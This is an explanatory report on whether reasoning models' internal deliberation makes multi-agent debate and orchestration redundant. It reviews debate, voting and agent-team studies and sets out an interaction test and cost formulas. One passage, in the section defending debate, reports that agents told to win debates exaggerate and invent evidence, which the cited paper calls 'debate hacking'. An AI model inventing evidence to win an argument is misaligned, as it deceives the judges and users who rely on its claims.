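# Whether internal deliberation in reasoning models replaces multi-agent debate and orchestration

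## Internal deliberation, external discussion, and what it means for one to replace the other

Large language models tend to answer hard questions better when they use more computation on each one. A single model can reason at length in writing before it answers, or several copies of a model can each answer, read what the others wrote, and revise. Researchers proposed the second method, multi-agent debate, in 2023, when models usually wrote out only short reasoning. Within two years, developers were training models to use the first method, and their reasoning contained a good deal of questioning, objecting and correcting, rather like a debate within one model. If the resemblance is more than superficial, running a debate between several models may be a waste of money, and perhaps so is using teams in which one model plans and others carry out parts of the plan.

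### Reasoning models and their traces

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Models produce text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) defines thinking tokens as those used for intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens per response.

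The Chinese company DeepSeek has described in detail how such traces come about. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model, skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions, and told the model only to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. For each training question the model wrote 16 attempts. A rule-based check rewarded an attempt for a correct answer and for keeping to the format. The algorithm then scored each attempt against the others in its group,

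$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and made the text of above-average attempts more probable. Nothing in the reward concerned the content of the reasoning. The traces grew longer anyway, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Partway through an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the beginning.

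In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) sort such passages into four behaviours: a question that the trace goes on to answer, a shift to another approach, a conflict with something already written (one of their examples is "Wait, that can't be right"), and a reconciliation of the conflicting views. They call the whole discussion-like exchange a society of thought. A plainer name is internal deliberation, meaning questioning, disagreement, checking and reconciliation within one model's trace. A long trace can contain little or no deliberation, as when a model works through every case in order without doubting a step.

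### Discussion between model calls

In work on multi-agent systems, an agent is one instance of a model, often the same model as the other agents, with its own prompt and its own text to read. A group of agents counts as a discussion, or at least a collaboration, when some of them read what others wrote. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an evaluation method for multi-agent systems, classifies systems on this basis. Throughout this report, "external structure" likewise means several model calls that read one another's output.

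Self-consistency samples one model several times on the same question and takes the most common answer. It uses many calls, but it falls outside that definition because no sample has access to the others. On the AIME problems above, this kind of voting raised the score of DeepSeek's model from 77.9% to 86.7%. So a gain from running a model many times is not necessarily a gain from discussion, even when each run includes a long trace.

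External structure commonly takes one of three forms. The first is multi-agent debate. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), each agent first answers alone, then receives the others' answers with a request to update its own. This exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds. The second form, critique and revision, needs only two roles. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a "reasoner" writes a solution, and a "reviser" writes down what is wrong with it, then produces a new solution from the old one and the criticism.

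In orchestration, one model plans and hands parts of the task to other instances. Anthropic's engineers described a typical case in 2025, in an account of their research tool that Simon Willison quotes. A lead agent plans the research and creates other agents, which search in parallel, each with its own context window (the text a model can take in at once), and condense their findings for the lead. *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) also describes orchestration as dividing and delegating work, with little reasoning back and forth. A trace full of objections and corrections resembles a debate or a critique much more than it resembles ten parallel searches, so evidence that traces replace debate would not, without further argument, show that they also replace orchestration.

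The line between internal and external is awkward to draw for critique. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts a model rereading its own draft in one continuous context as more thinking, whereas a fresh call that reads the same draft with a reviser's prompt is external structure. The text might be nearly identical in both cases.

### One question, two routes

Du and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a school problem that asks for the total number of gems in a chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In the first round, agent 2 correctly finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. Agent 1 writes $x$ for the number of rubies but gives the number of emeralds as $2(x-35)$, wrongly subtracting 35 from the rubies. It then tries values of $x$ more or less at random and settles on 225.

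In the second round, each agent reads both solutions. Agent 2 stays with 595. Agent 1 corrects the number of rubies to 140 but repeats half of its earlier mistake, computing the emeralds as $2 \times 140 - 35 = 245$ and getting a total of 560. It doesn't adopt 595 until the third round. The debate uses six model calls, although Agent 2 had the correct answer in the first round.

A reasoning model could make the same mistake and correct it within one call, as in this invented trace: "Let the rubies be x, so the emeralds are 2(x − 35). Wait, the 35 is the gap between rubies and diamonds, and I have taken it off the emeralds. Rubies: 175 − 35 = 140. Emeralds: 280. Total 595. Check: 595 − 280 − 140 = 175, which matches." The sentence beginning "Wait" contains the objection that a second agent raised in the debate.

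When a model corrects an error within a single trace, every earlier step is still available to it, whereas an agent in a debate has to work from what the other agent wrote down. Tran and Kiela centre their comparison on this difference. But agent 2 reached 595 before reading any of agent 1's confused reasoning, while the second half of a single trace always depends on the first half. Neither difference shows which approach gives better answers.

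### A test with four accuracies

To ask whether thinking replaces discussion is to ask what happens to the value of discussion once thinking is present. That takes four measurements on the same questions with the same model:

| | One agent | With external structure |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | $A_{00}$ | $A_{01}$ |
| Thinking on | $A_{10}$ | $A_{11}$ |

The left-hand column holds the single-agent baselines, the scores of one model working alone. The gain from structure is $A_{01}-A_{00}$ with thinking off and $A_{11}-A_{10}$ with thinking on, and the interaction is the difference between them:

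$$I = (A_{11}-A_{10}) - (A_{01}-A_{00}).$$

If $I$ is negative, thinking and structure are substitutes, since having one lowers the value of the other. If $I$ is positive, they are complements. Full replacement requires more than a negative $I$. Structure must help with thinking off ($A_{01} > A_{00}$), since otherwise there is nothing to replace, and it must add nothing with thinking on ($A_{11} \le A_{10}$).

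The formula is symmetric, so $I$ is also the gain from thinking with structure on, minus the gain from thinking with structure off. A negative $I$ therefore doesn't show which of the two made the other redundant. Determining that requires comparing the individual cells, especially to see whether thinking alone ($A_{10}$) does at least as well as structure alone ($A_{01}$), and checking how much compute each uses.

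Researchers, including Li and colleagues, have filled in all four cells for some models. For several of the strongest commercial models, nobody outside the company can do this, because reasoning can't be turned off. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects a request for no reasoning, and thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's documentation. In older Claude models such as Opus 4.8, thinking is off by default. With the newest models, an experimenter can at best compare low effort with high effort, which is a weaker test because even the low setting may include some deliberation.

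### Three claims, and two other explanations

People who say that reasoning models have made multi-agent systems obsolete may mean any of three things. The mildest claim is that the gain from multi-agent structure shrinks as models improve or begin to think at length, which in the four-cell test means $I < 0$. A stronger claim is that the gain falls to zero or below, so that $A_{11} \le A_{10}$. The strongest is that the gain falls because deliberation inside the trace already makes the corrections that a discussion would have made. Accuracy figures can establish the first two claims, but they can't establish the third by themselves, since at least two other causes would produce the same figures.

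A ceiling effect, in which measured gains shrink because a score is already close to its maximum, can look like substitution. In an invented example, structure lifts a weak model from 60% to 70% and a strong one from 90% to 92.5%. If the strong model is simply the weak one with thinking switched on, then $I = 2.5 - 10 = -7.5$ points, which would look like substantial substitution. But structure removed the same proportion of errors in both cases, a quarter, because it fixed 10 of the weak model's 40 errors per hundred questions and 2.5 of the strong model's 10.

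Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula that makes this easy to see. Let $p$ be accuracy before a round of discussion, let the repair rate be the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, and let the damage rate be the chance that a right answer becomes wrong. Then

$$\text{gain} = (1-p)\times\text{repair rate} - p\times\text{damage rate}.$$

A repair rate of 0.25 and a damage rate of zero reproduce the example exactly. If discussion also spoils 5% of right answers, the weak model rises from 60% to 67% and the strong one falls from 90% to 88%. At these rates, discussion lowers accuracy whenever the starting accuracy is above about 83%, because there are too few wrong answers to repair and too many right ones to spoil. The gain from discussion turned negative for the strongest single agents in some measurements from 2025, and this could happen even if the repair and damage rates had not changed.

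The example also suggests a fairer standard for judging the strongest claim. Thinking fixed 30 of the weak model's 40 errors. If discussion fixes a random quarter of any set of errors, independently of thinking, it should fix 2.5 of the remaining 10 and bring the score to 92.5%. If thinking and discussion did the same job, most of the questions that discussion used to fix would already be among the 30, and the final score would be lower than 92.5%. Even a lower score wouldn't be conclusive, because the errors that remain after a long trace are probably the hardest ones, and a debate might fail on them for that reason alone.

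The other rival explanation is unequal compute. A debate uses far more text than a single short answer, so part of its advantage with thinking off may come from the extra computation, whatever the agents say to each other. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how much more. If $K$ agents run for $T$ rounds and each reads only the question and the others' latest messages, the debate costs as many tokens as

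$$KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent answers, where $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in one prompt and answer together. For the two agents and three rounds of the treasure chest, with prompt and answer equally long, that makes eight. A vote among eight separate answers would be a fair opponent for that debate. One answer is not. Switch thinking on, and the lone model already spends thousands of tokens, after which further tokens may well buy less. The gain from structure would then shrink even if the traces held nothing but patient calculation.

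The remedy is a matched budget, which allows both systems the same amount of a stated resource. The choice of resource matters because a budget of thinking tokens, for example, doesn't count the messages that agents read from one another. A debate can therefore use the same number of thinking tokens as a single agent and still use more compute.

A direct test of the strongest claim would have to interfere with the deliberation itself, for example by suppressing the questioning and backtracking in a trace while keeping its length the same. If external discussion then became valuable again, that would be much better evidence for the claim than repeated findings that the gains from discussion shrink.

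### Cost, delay and published gains

People who build with these models need to weigh the size of the gain against its cost. According to Constellation Research, Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2025 that agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The cost of a debate is also hard to predict. On a set of school science questions, with thinking off, Li and colleagues saw some debate-style runs reach about 70,000 tokens, and failures clustered among the expensive runs. Thinking adds cost too, since OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, although its interface does not show their text.

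Delay depends partly on how much of the work can run in parallel. A trace is sequential, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* warns developers that extended thinking makes responses slower. Independent samples can run at the same time, so a vote takes about as long as its slowest sample. Agents in a debate can also run in parallel within a round, but the next round can't begin until every message has arrived, and if the agents are reasoning models, each round includes a full trace. Orchestration may save time when the parts of a task are independent.

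Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzes results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025, covering 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A single run averaged 67.0% and a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote over the debaters' five opening answers, given before any of them had read another's, averaged 74.7%. The vote used less compute than the debate and scored about 3 points higher.

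## 2023 to 2025: debate between models is proposed and then compared with voting

The early case for debate was based on how models made mistakes in 2023. Du and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, which wrote a short solution and stopped. If it misread a quantity early in the solution, the error carried through the rest. Asking the model how sure it was didn't help, because it reported high confidence in every answer. Comparing several runs was more useful. Their answers tended to differ where the model was uncertain and agree where it was confident, so the comparison could expose errors that no single run revealed.

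Du and colleagues explained multi-agent debate by comparing it to one person checking their own work. Someone in an exam works out the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 from its base and height, then again with the law of cosines. If the results differ, the person holds a mental "debate" and re-examines both until they agree. Multi-agent debate was an attempt to produce this behaviour in models that didn't show it on their own.

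### The protocol and its first results

The debate procedure needs only ordinary access to a model. Between rounds, a program pastes the other agents' full solutions into each agent's context, and then all agents revise their answers at the same time. Agents have no assigned roles, and there is no judge. They usually converge on one answer, and in later versions a majority vote settles any remaining disagreement. Du and colleagues found that revision prompts encouraging agents to trust their own solutions led to slower agreement but better final answers.

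Most of their tests used three agents and two rounds. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Task | One agent | One agent, criticising itself | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School maths problems | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9 | 57.7 | not tested | 71.1 |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0 | 68.3 | not tested | 73.8 |
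| Legal chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | not tested | 45.2 |

Self-criticism, shown in the second column, is the closest thing in 2023 to internal deliberation. It helped on only three of the five tasks and made results worse on the other two, lowering the score on the exam questions by six points. Models of that generation were poor at reviewing their own work, which is the main reason for bringing in another instance.

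Du and colleagues compared debate with voting. Debate led by four points on school maths, which is within the error margins because they used only a hundred problems, and by almost 13 points on arithmetic, which is outside them. But the vote used three answers, while the debate made six calls, half of them with long inputs. By the token formula in the previous section, a debate of this size uses about as many tokens as nine independent answers when prompt and answer are equally long.

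Debate can also produce a correct answer that none of the models gave at first, which a vote can't. In one example from Du and colleagues, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. At 40%, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes, because it counted only the remaining 120 GB after the restart. Google's Bard answered 100 minutes. After reading Bard's faulty solution, ChatGPT reached the right answer of 160 minutes, adding the 40 minutes lost, 20 for the restart and 100 for the whole file. On 20 such problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone 14, and the two in debate 17. Du and colleagues also reported debates that settled on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed.

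### 2024: stronger prompts and sensitive settings

A single agent with a bare prompt is a weak opponent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, gave it a better prompt and repeated the comparison, again with a GPT-3.5 model. They used 460 logic questions, in which the model judges whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises, plus 100 questions of common sense and 100 of school maths. The better prompt contained a demonstration, meaning one worked example. For the logic questions, the example labelled every premise and cited the labels at each step of the reasoning. Average accuracy over the three sets came out as follows:

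| | One agent | Debate among three |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 67.4% | 71.7% |
| With demonstration | 75.6% | 73.9% |

This comparison has the same form as the four-cell test in the previous section, with a demonstration in place of thinking. Debate gained 4.3 points without the demonstration and lost 1.8 with it, an interaction of about −6 points. A simple way of making one model reason more carefully had therefore already removed the benefit of debate, even though no reasoning model was involved.

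The result is limited because someone has to write the demonstration and two of the question sets were small. Wang and colleagues also built a discussion method in which six agents read full explanations from their own group but only bare answers from the other groups. With the demonstration included, this method scored 77.4% on the logic questions against 76.1% for the single agent, so discussion still helped slightly there. Discussions most often went wrong when an agent with the right answer abandoned it after reading the others' answers.

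Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) suspected that settings mattered as much as prompts. In *Should we be going MAD?*, published at a conference in 2024, they tested many configurations of three debate systems and several alternatives on seven question sets, mostly with GPT-3.5. No system scored highest on every set. With its best configuration, Du's protocol reached 64% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, against 60% for self-consistency. On clinical questions from MMLU, self-consistency led by 78% to 73%.

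Picking the best configuration after seeing the scores inflates every system's results, so Smit and colleagues also chose each system's settings on other question sets of the same kind, then tested the system on a new set. On the medical sets, self-consistency was one of the two best methods. On the non-medical sets, a single agent beat every method except self-consistency and one debate system, Multi-Persona.

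Multi-Persona has an "angel" that argues for an answer, a "devil" that argues against it, and a judge. At first it was the worst system on the medical exam. Smit and colleagues then added a line to the prompt telling an agent to agree with the others a stated percentage of the time. At 90% agreement, it scored higher than every other system, including those without debate. They had chosen that percentage on a subset of the same dataset, which probably inflates the result. The result is also odd support for debate, since the system did best when the devil was told to disagree only rarely. On 50 trick arithmetic questions, more disagreement helped, presumably because the obvious first answer to a trick question is wrong.

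Smit and colleagues partly defended debate by reading this sensitivity as a sign that debate may not be worse, only harder to tune. Tuning is still a practical problem, because a user facing new questions doesn't know whether they call for 90% agreement or stubborn opposition, and voting doesn't require that choice.

### February 2025: five methods, nine benchmarks

Both of these studies were narrow, one in its question sets and the other in its medical emphasis. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* They tested five debate methods, including Du's and Multi-Persona, on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The four models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each method had a budget of about six model calls per question.

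They mainly compared debate with chain of thought, which here means one agent whose prompt includes "Let's think step by step". Each debate method did significantly better than that agent in at most 20% of the 36 pairings of model and benchmark. Self-consistency outperformed the single agent wherever it applied, which excluded programming because free-form programs are hard to put to a vote. In a later audit of such comparisons, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted debate ahead of repeated sampling in 19% of Zhang's and 21% of Smit's.

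The MMLU scores for GPT-4o-mini show how earlier papers could have reported gains in good faith. The model scored 65.3% when answering directly and 74.7% with Du's protocol. Debate methods beat direct answers in 34 of 45 comparisons using this model. But a single agent told to think step by step scored 80.7%, and a vote among such agents scored 82.1%. Part of the gap between debate and the step-by-step agent may come from prompts, since Zhang and colleagues kept each method's original implementation and the debaters may have received weaker instructions.

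Debate did better on mathematics. In Zhang and colleagues' table, Du's protocol with GPT-4o-mini beat chain of thought on both mathematics benchmarks and tied it on one other, although their text says it lost on all nine. On the harder mathematics benchmark, which consists of competition problems, debate scored 75.4%, compared with 72.9% for chain of thought and 74.0% for voting.

They also tried having each agent draw its model at random from a pool every time it responded. All the debate methods improved. Their explanation is that copies of one model share the same knowledge and blind spots, so exchanging answers adds little, whereas models with different training may not share them. A vote can also mix models, though, so the improvement doesn't necessarily come from discussion.

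### August 2025: the same agents, with and without the debate

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) isolated the effect of debate by comparing a vote on five agents' opening answers with a vote on their answers after debating.

Choi and colleagues compared a vote taken before debate with one taken after two rounds in which every agent read every other agent's responses. Across two small models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B) and seven benchmarks, the vote before debate averaged about 3 points higher, as the previous section reported. About half of that gap comes from Qwen's arithmetic results, which fell from 99% before debate to 76% after. Without arithmetic, the average across both models was 71.4% before debate and 70.3% after. It seems safer to conclude that debate added nothing to the vote than that it consistently did damage. Results from a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, fit that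 reading, since its scores before and after debate were within half a point of each other on both benchmarks tested.

Arithmetic had been debate's best result against voting in 2023. I​t was now the worst, with different models.

Choi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect no gain. In their model, an agent holds a certain weight of belief in each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. When it reads the other agents, it adds one unit of weight to an answer for every agent that gave it. Suppose the total weight is $S$ and the share on the correct answer is $p$. The agent reads $n$ answers, of which $c$ are correct, and its new share is

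$$p' = \frac{pS + c}{S + n}.$$

If the agents it reads are themselves right with probability $p$ on average, then the expected value of $c$ is $np$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{pS + np}{S+n} = p.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. With $S = 10$, $p = 0.6$ and five answers to read, the agent expects three to be correct, which would leave its belief at $9/15 = 0.6$. Five correct answers would raise it to 0.73, and five wrong ones would lower it to 0.4. A single debate can therefore change the agent's belief, but the average change across debates is zero.

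If five independent agents each choose the right one of two options with probability 0.6, a majority vote is right about 68% of the time. Adding more agents raises that figure towards 100%, provided each agent is more likely to choose the correct answer than any other. If a wrong answer is more likely, voting is less accurate than relying on a single agent.

These two results may also explain why long debates did worse than short ones. Qwen's average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five, and Llama's also fell. If agents adopt one another's answers, each stays as accurate on average, but they increasingly make the same errors. In the extreme case, all five copy the same agent, and the final vote is no more accurate than that agent's answer.

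The theorem's result depends on its assumption that agents count answers and never examine arguments, so that a valid proof has no more influence than a mistake. Carla's download problem is a counterexample, because ChatGPT arrived at 160 minutes in a discussion where no agent had proposed it. If sound arguments were generally more persuasive than unsound ones, $p$ would drift upward. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual agents barely changed from round to round. That matches the theorem, but the same result would appear if agents did respond to arguments and their corrections happened to offset their new errors.

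The next experiments were meant to create an upward drift. When an oracle (a program that knows the right answers) stopped agents from abandoning a correct answer, Qwen's average after three rounds rose from 71.1% to 82.6%, well above the 76.9% from a plain vote before any debate. Debate could therefore improve accuracy substantially if agents could tell which answers to keep. Without an oracle, the nearest substitute was the majority answer. In one variant, an agent kept its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority, and in another it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both variants improved the debate, to about 76% at best, but neither exceeded the plain vote.

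### The defence of debate

Most of these experiments tested variations on one design, in which all the agents read each other's full responses and then vote. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, reports that the field settled on this design by convention, without systematic comparison. Poor results from this design therefore may not apply to other forms of debate.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) makes this case by looking at what each protocol rewards. Agents told to win will exaggerate and invent evidence. In the matching worst case from game theory, where debaters care only about the verdict, there is always an equilibrium in which their messages give the judge no information. Agents told to reach agreement, as in Du's protocol, tend to drop informative disagreements. Chen and colleagues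 call both failures "debate hacking".

In their alternative, two debaters help the judge. Each supports its claims with quotations, which a program checks against the source text. Each also adds what the other has missed and concedes points where the other is right. If the two agree at the start, there is no debate.

The task was to decide whether a response written by GPT-4 contains a mistake. Because different models miss different mistakes, pairs that were right whenever either member was right would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than their better member. Chen and colleagues measured performance by F2, a score out of 100 that penalises missed mistakes more than false alarms. Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-70B together averaged 83.5 with the new protocol. The better of the two alone scored 81.0, Du's kind of debate 82.1, and competitive debate 62.1. With equal numbers of tokens,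 the new protocol also beat self-consistency with 14 samples from either model, and votes that pooled samples from both models levelled off below its score.

This is the best evidence from the period that reading another model's argument can improve on a vote. The gain was small and depended on the two models having similar ability, since a weaker partner could make the pair do worse than the stronger model alone. The task was also one in which a single quotation can decide the answer. On school maths, with smaller models and 16 calls per question, the new protocol scored 90.6% and a single model 90.8%. On the 2024 AIME, the protocol solved 6 of 30 problems and the single model solved 4, a difference too small to mean much.

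Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested debate with nine models and 13 datasets in *M3MAD-Bench* and found mixed results. On text questions, Du's protocol with three agents beat a five-sample vote for four of the five models tested, by between 0.5 and 1.3 points on average, and lost by 0.2 points for the fifth. Debate did better here than in Choi's experiments, but it also used more compute than the vote. On the earlier assumption about lengths, three agents over two rounds use as much compute as roughly nine answers, and the vote had five. A method built on opposition between agents did far worse. With Llama 3.1-8B it averaged 38.2%, compared with 51.0% for asking the model directly.

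They also varied the number of agents and the number of rounds separately. Going from two agents to six raised accuracy on competition maths unevenly from 53.4% to 56.6%, and on a set of visual maths problems from 66.6% to 70.2%. More rounds left accuracy flat or slightly lower. This pattern is expected if debate works mainly as a vote, because extra agents add votes while extra rounds only prolong the discussion. On the competition problems, five Llama 3.1-8B agents scored 57.0% by debating and 56.8% by voting.

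Mixing models helped less here than Zhang and colleagues had found. A mixed team usually scored between the worst and best single-model teams, and under Du's protocol it tied with the best on text questions, at 72.9%. Someone who already knows which model is strongest therefore has less to gain from mixing. Li, Duan and colleagues also reviewed 100 failed debates by hand. In 65, the agents had reinforced one another's mistakes, and in another 17, the right answer had come up during the debate but was not chosen as the final answer.

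### Hardly any reasoning models took part

Du, Wang, Smit, Zhang, Choi and their colleagues all used models that were not trained to write long reasoning traces, and so did *M3MAD-Bench*. Many of these models reasoned for a few lines before answering, which is much less than a reasoning model writes. *M3MAD-Bench* also capped responses at 4,096 tokens, which would have cut off many reasoning models' traces partway through.

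Chen and colleagues are the exception, because they included the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in two of their pairs. Alone, DeepSeek-R1 missed more mistakes than GPT-4o-mini and had a lower F2 score (74.1 against 82.2). Pairing it with Llama 3.1-70B, which also acted as judge, produced a score of 84.7, three points above Llama alone. Pairing it with GPT-4o-mini brought no gain. Each figure comes from a single run, and neither pair consisted of two reasoning models.

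These studies cover the row of the four-cell test with thinking off, but almost none of the row with thinking on. Their results still narrow down what deliberation inside a trace would have to replace, because voting gave most of debate's advantage over a single answer without any exchange of arguments. A long trace doesn't obviously make voting redundant, since voting still raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's reasoning model by almost nine points.

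## 2025: stronger single agents gain less from added agents

Most early debate studies used GPT-3.5-generation models or small open ones, which developers soon replaced with better models. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether the published gains from multi-agent systems would hold with the better models. They ran nine existing systems on 15 datasets covering programming, maths, travel planning, financial analysis and a few other tasks.

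They looked again because reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had arrived. But they didn't test o3, and they used Gemini 2.5 Pro in only two experiments. Their default model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which doesn't write a long reasoning trace.

### Old gains, measured again

For three systems, Gao and colleagues set the originally reported results with ChatGPT beside new ones with Gemini 2.0 Flash. These are the accuracies in per cent:

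| System and test | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT, several agents | Gemini alone | Gemini, several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated software company (HumanEval, programming) | 67.0 | 87.7 | 90.2 | 93.2 |
| Analyst and coder (MBPP, programming) | 52.2 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| Du's debate (GSM8K, school maths) | 77 | 85 | 93.8 | 94.6 |

The gains fell from 20.7, 16.0 and 8 points to 3.0, 1.2 and 0.8. Part of the fall is a ceiling effect, because the newer model made fewer errors to fix. But the added agents also fixed a smaller share of the errors. The simulated company removed 63% of ChatGPT's errors and 31% of Gemini's. For the other two systems, the share fell from about a third to 6% and 13%.

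The comparison is rough because the ChatGPT figures come from each system's own paper, and because Gao and colleagues changed the analyst-and-coder system after failing to reproduce its reported gains. The debate's remaining gain is also too small to trust. In another of Gao and colleagues' tables, the same debate with the same Gemini model scores 93.6%, slightly below the single agent's 94.0%.

On harder problems the trend was different. The AIME set had 60 problems from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 10 alone and 13 in a debate, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 15 and 23, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 53 and 55. The gain rose from three problems to eight as the model improved, then fell to two with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model that solved nearly all the problems alone. With all three models, debate also solved every problem that the single agent had solved. Debate fixed a larger share of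 Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors (2 of 7) than of Gemini 2.0 Flash's (8 of 45), but two problems are too few to support a conclusion. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, debate used about 11 times as many tokens per problem as the single agent, and Gao and colleagues didn't compare it with a vote that used the same number of tokens.

Their other experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro was on 30 small programs, mostly games. The model alone produced 24 working programs, while two multi-agent systems produced 10 and 11. But the multi-agent results came from stored runs by other researchers, at least some of them with GPT-4o, so the experiment compares a newer model with an older one as much as it compares one agent with several.

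### Why the lead shrank, and a way to use both

Gao and colleagues compared the results question by question and found that the single agent and the multi-agent system were both right or both wrong on about 80% of questions. When they replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the number of questions that both solved went up, while the number that only one of them solved changed little. They explain this by saying that the agent with the hardest step limits the whole system. If a single agent can do that step, the others are unnecessary, and if it can't, dividing up the rest of the task doesn't help.

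They also found that extra agents could do harm. In programming, agents upstream of the coder listed so many unlikely cases (empty strings, strings of spaces, trailing spaces) that the coder failed the task. Only about a quarter of the analyst's message to the coder improved accuracy. In one maths debate, a solver reached the right answer, 55, but the summarising agent passed on only that the three solvers disagreed. In the next round, the same solver answered 28.

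Each kind of system solves some questions that the other misses, so Gao and colleagues proposed combining them. In their routing scheme, a model rates the difficulty of each request and sends only the hard ones to the multi-agent system. On a mixture of school and AIME problems, routing was about 2% more accurate than sending everything to debate, at half the cost.

Their other scheme, a cascade, tries the single agent first and calls the multi-agent system only if a check rejects the answer. If the single agent succeeds on a share $s$ of requests, the average cost is

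$$C_{\text{single}} + (1-s)\,C_{\text{multi}}.$$

On AIME, where $s$ was 0.25, the single agent used 4,010 tokens per attempt and a debate used 81,159, counting output tokens double because providers charge more for them. The cascade therefore used $4{,}010 + 0.75 \times 81{,}159 \approx 64{,}880$ tokens, 20% fewer than debating every problem. On school maths, where the single agent rarely failed, it used 88% fewer.

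The cascade's accuracy depends on how reliable its check is. Gao and colleagues used the benchmarks' own answers and program tests as the check, so the cascade could never score below either system. A programmer with a good test suite could check results almost as reliably, but someone with a new maths problem and no answer key could not.

### 260 configurations

These tests mostly ask for one answer or one piece of code. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied tasks in which an agent has to act, see what happens and change its plan. (The first author, Yubin Kim, is not the Kim of the society-of-thought paper.) They compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs:

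- Independent: three agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs together without a vote.
- Centralised: an orchestrator directs three agents and combines their findings.
- Decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also write to one another.

The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four benchmarks used all nine models and two used eight, each under five designs, for a total of 260 configurations. Prompts, tools and the average number of reasoning tokens (4,800 per trial) were the same throughout. But a centralised team took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and used about three times as many tokens per success.

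Averaged over all six benchmarks, the designs were close. The single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time, the decentralised team 47.7%, the centralised team 46.3% and the hybrid 45.2%. Only the independent agents were clearly worse, at 37.0%. The averages conceal very large differences between benchmarks, which this table lists in order of the single agent's success rate. The percentages in brackets are relative changes:

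| Benchmark | One agent | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | Decentralised, 34.7 (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4 | Independent, 35.0 (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8 (−19.2%) |
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | Centralised, 63.1 (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2 | Hybrid, 51.1 (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4 (−14.9%) |
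| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8 | Hybrid, 34.6 (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0 (−70.0%) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | Decentralised, 66.4 (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |

Relative changes make gains on low scores look bigger than similar losses on high ones. The centralised team gained 28 points on financial analysis (+80.8%) and lost 29 on planning (−50.3%).

Kim and colleagues examined the logs to see why the results on the two tasks differed so much. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third had necessary work. Financial analysis is much easier to divide among agents. One can read the news, another can read the company's regulatory filings, and a third can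 assess the effect on operations. A single agent working through the same sources ran out of turns before it had examined any of them in depth.

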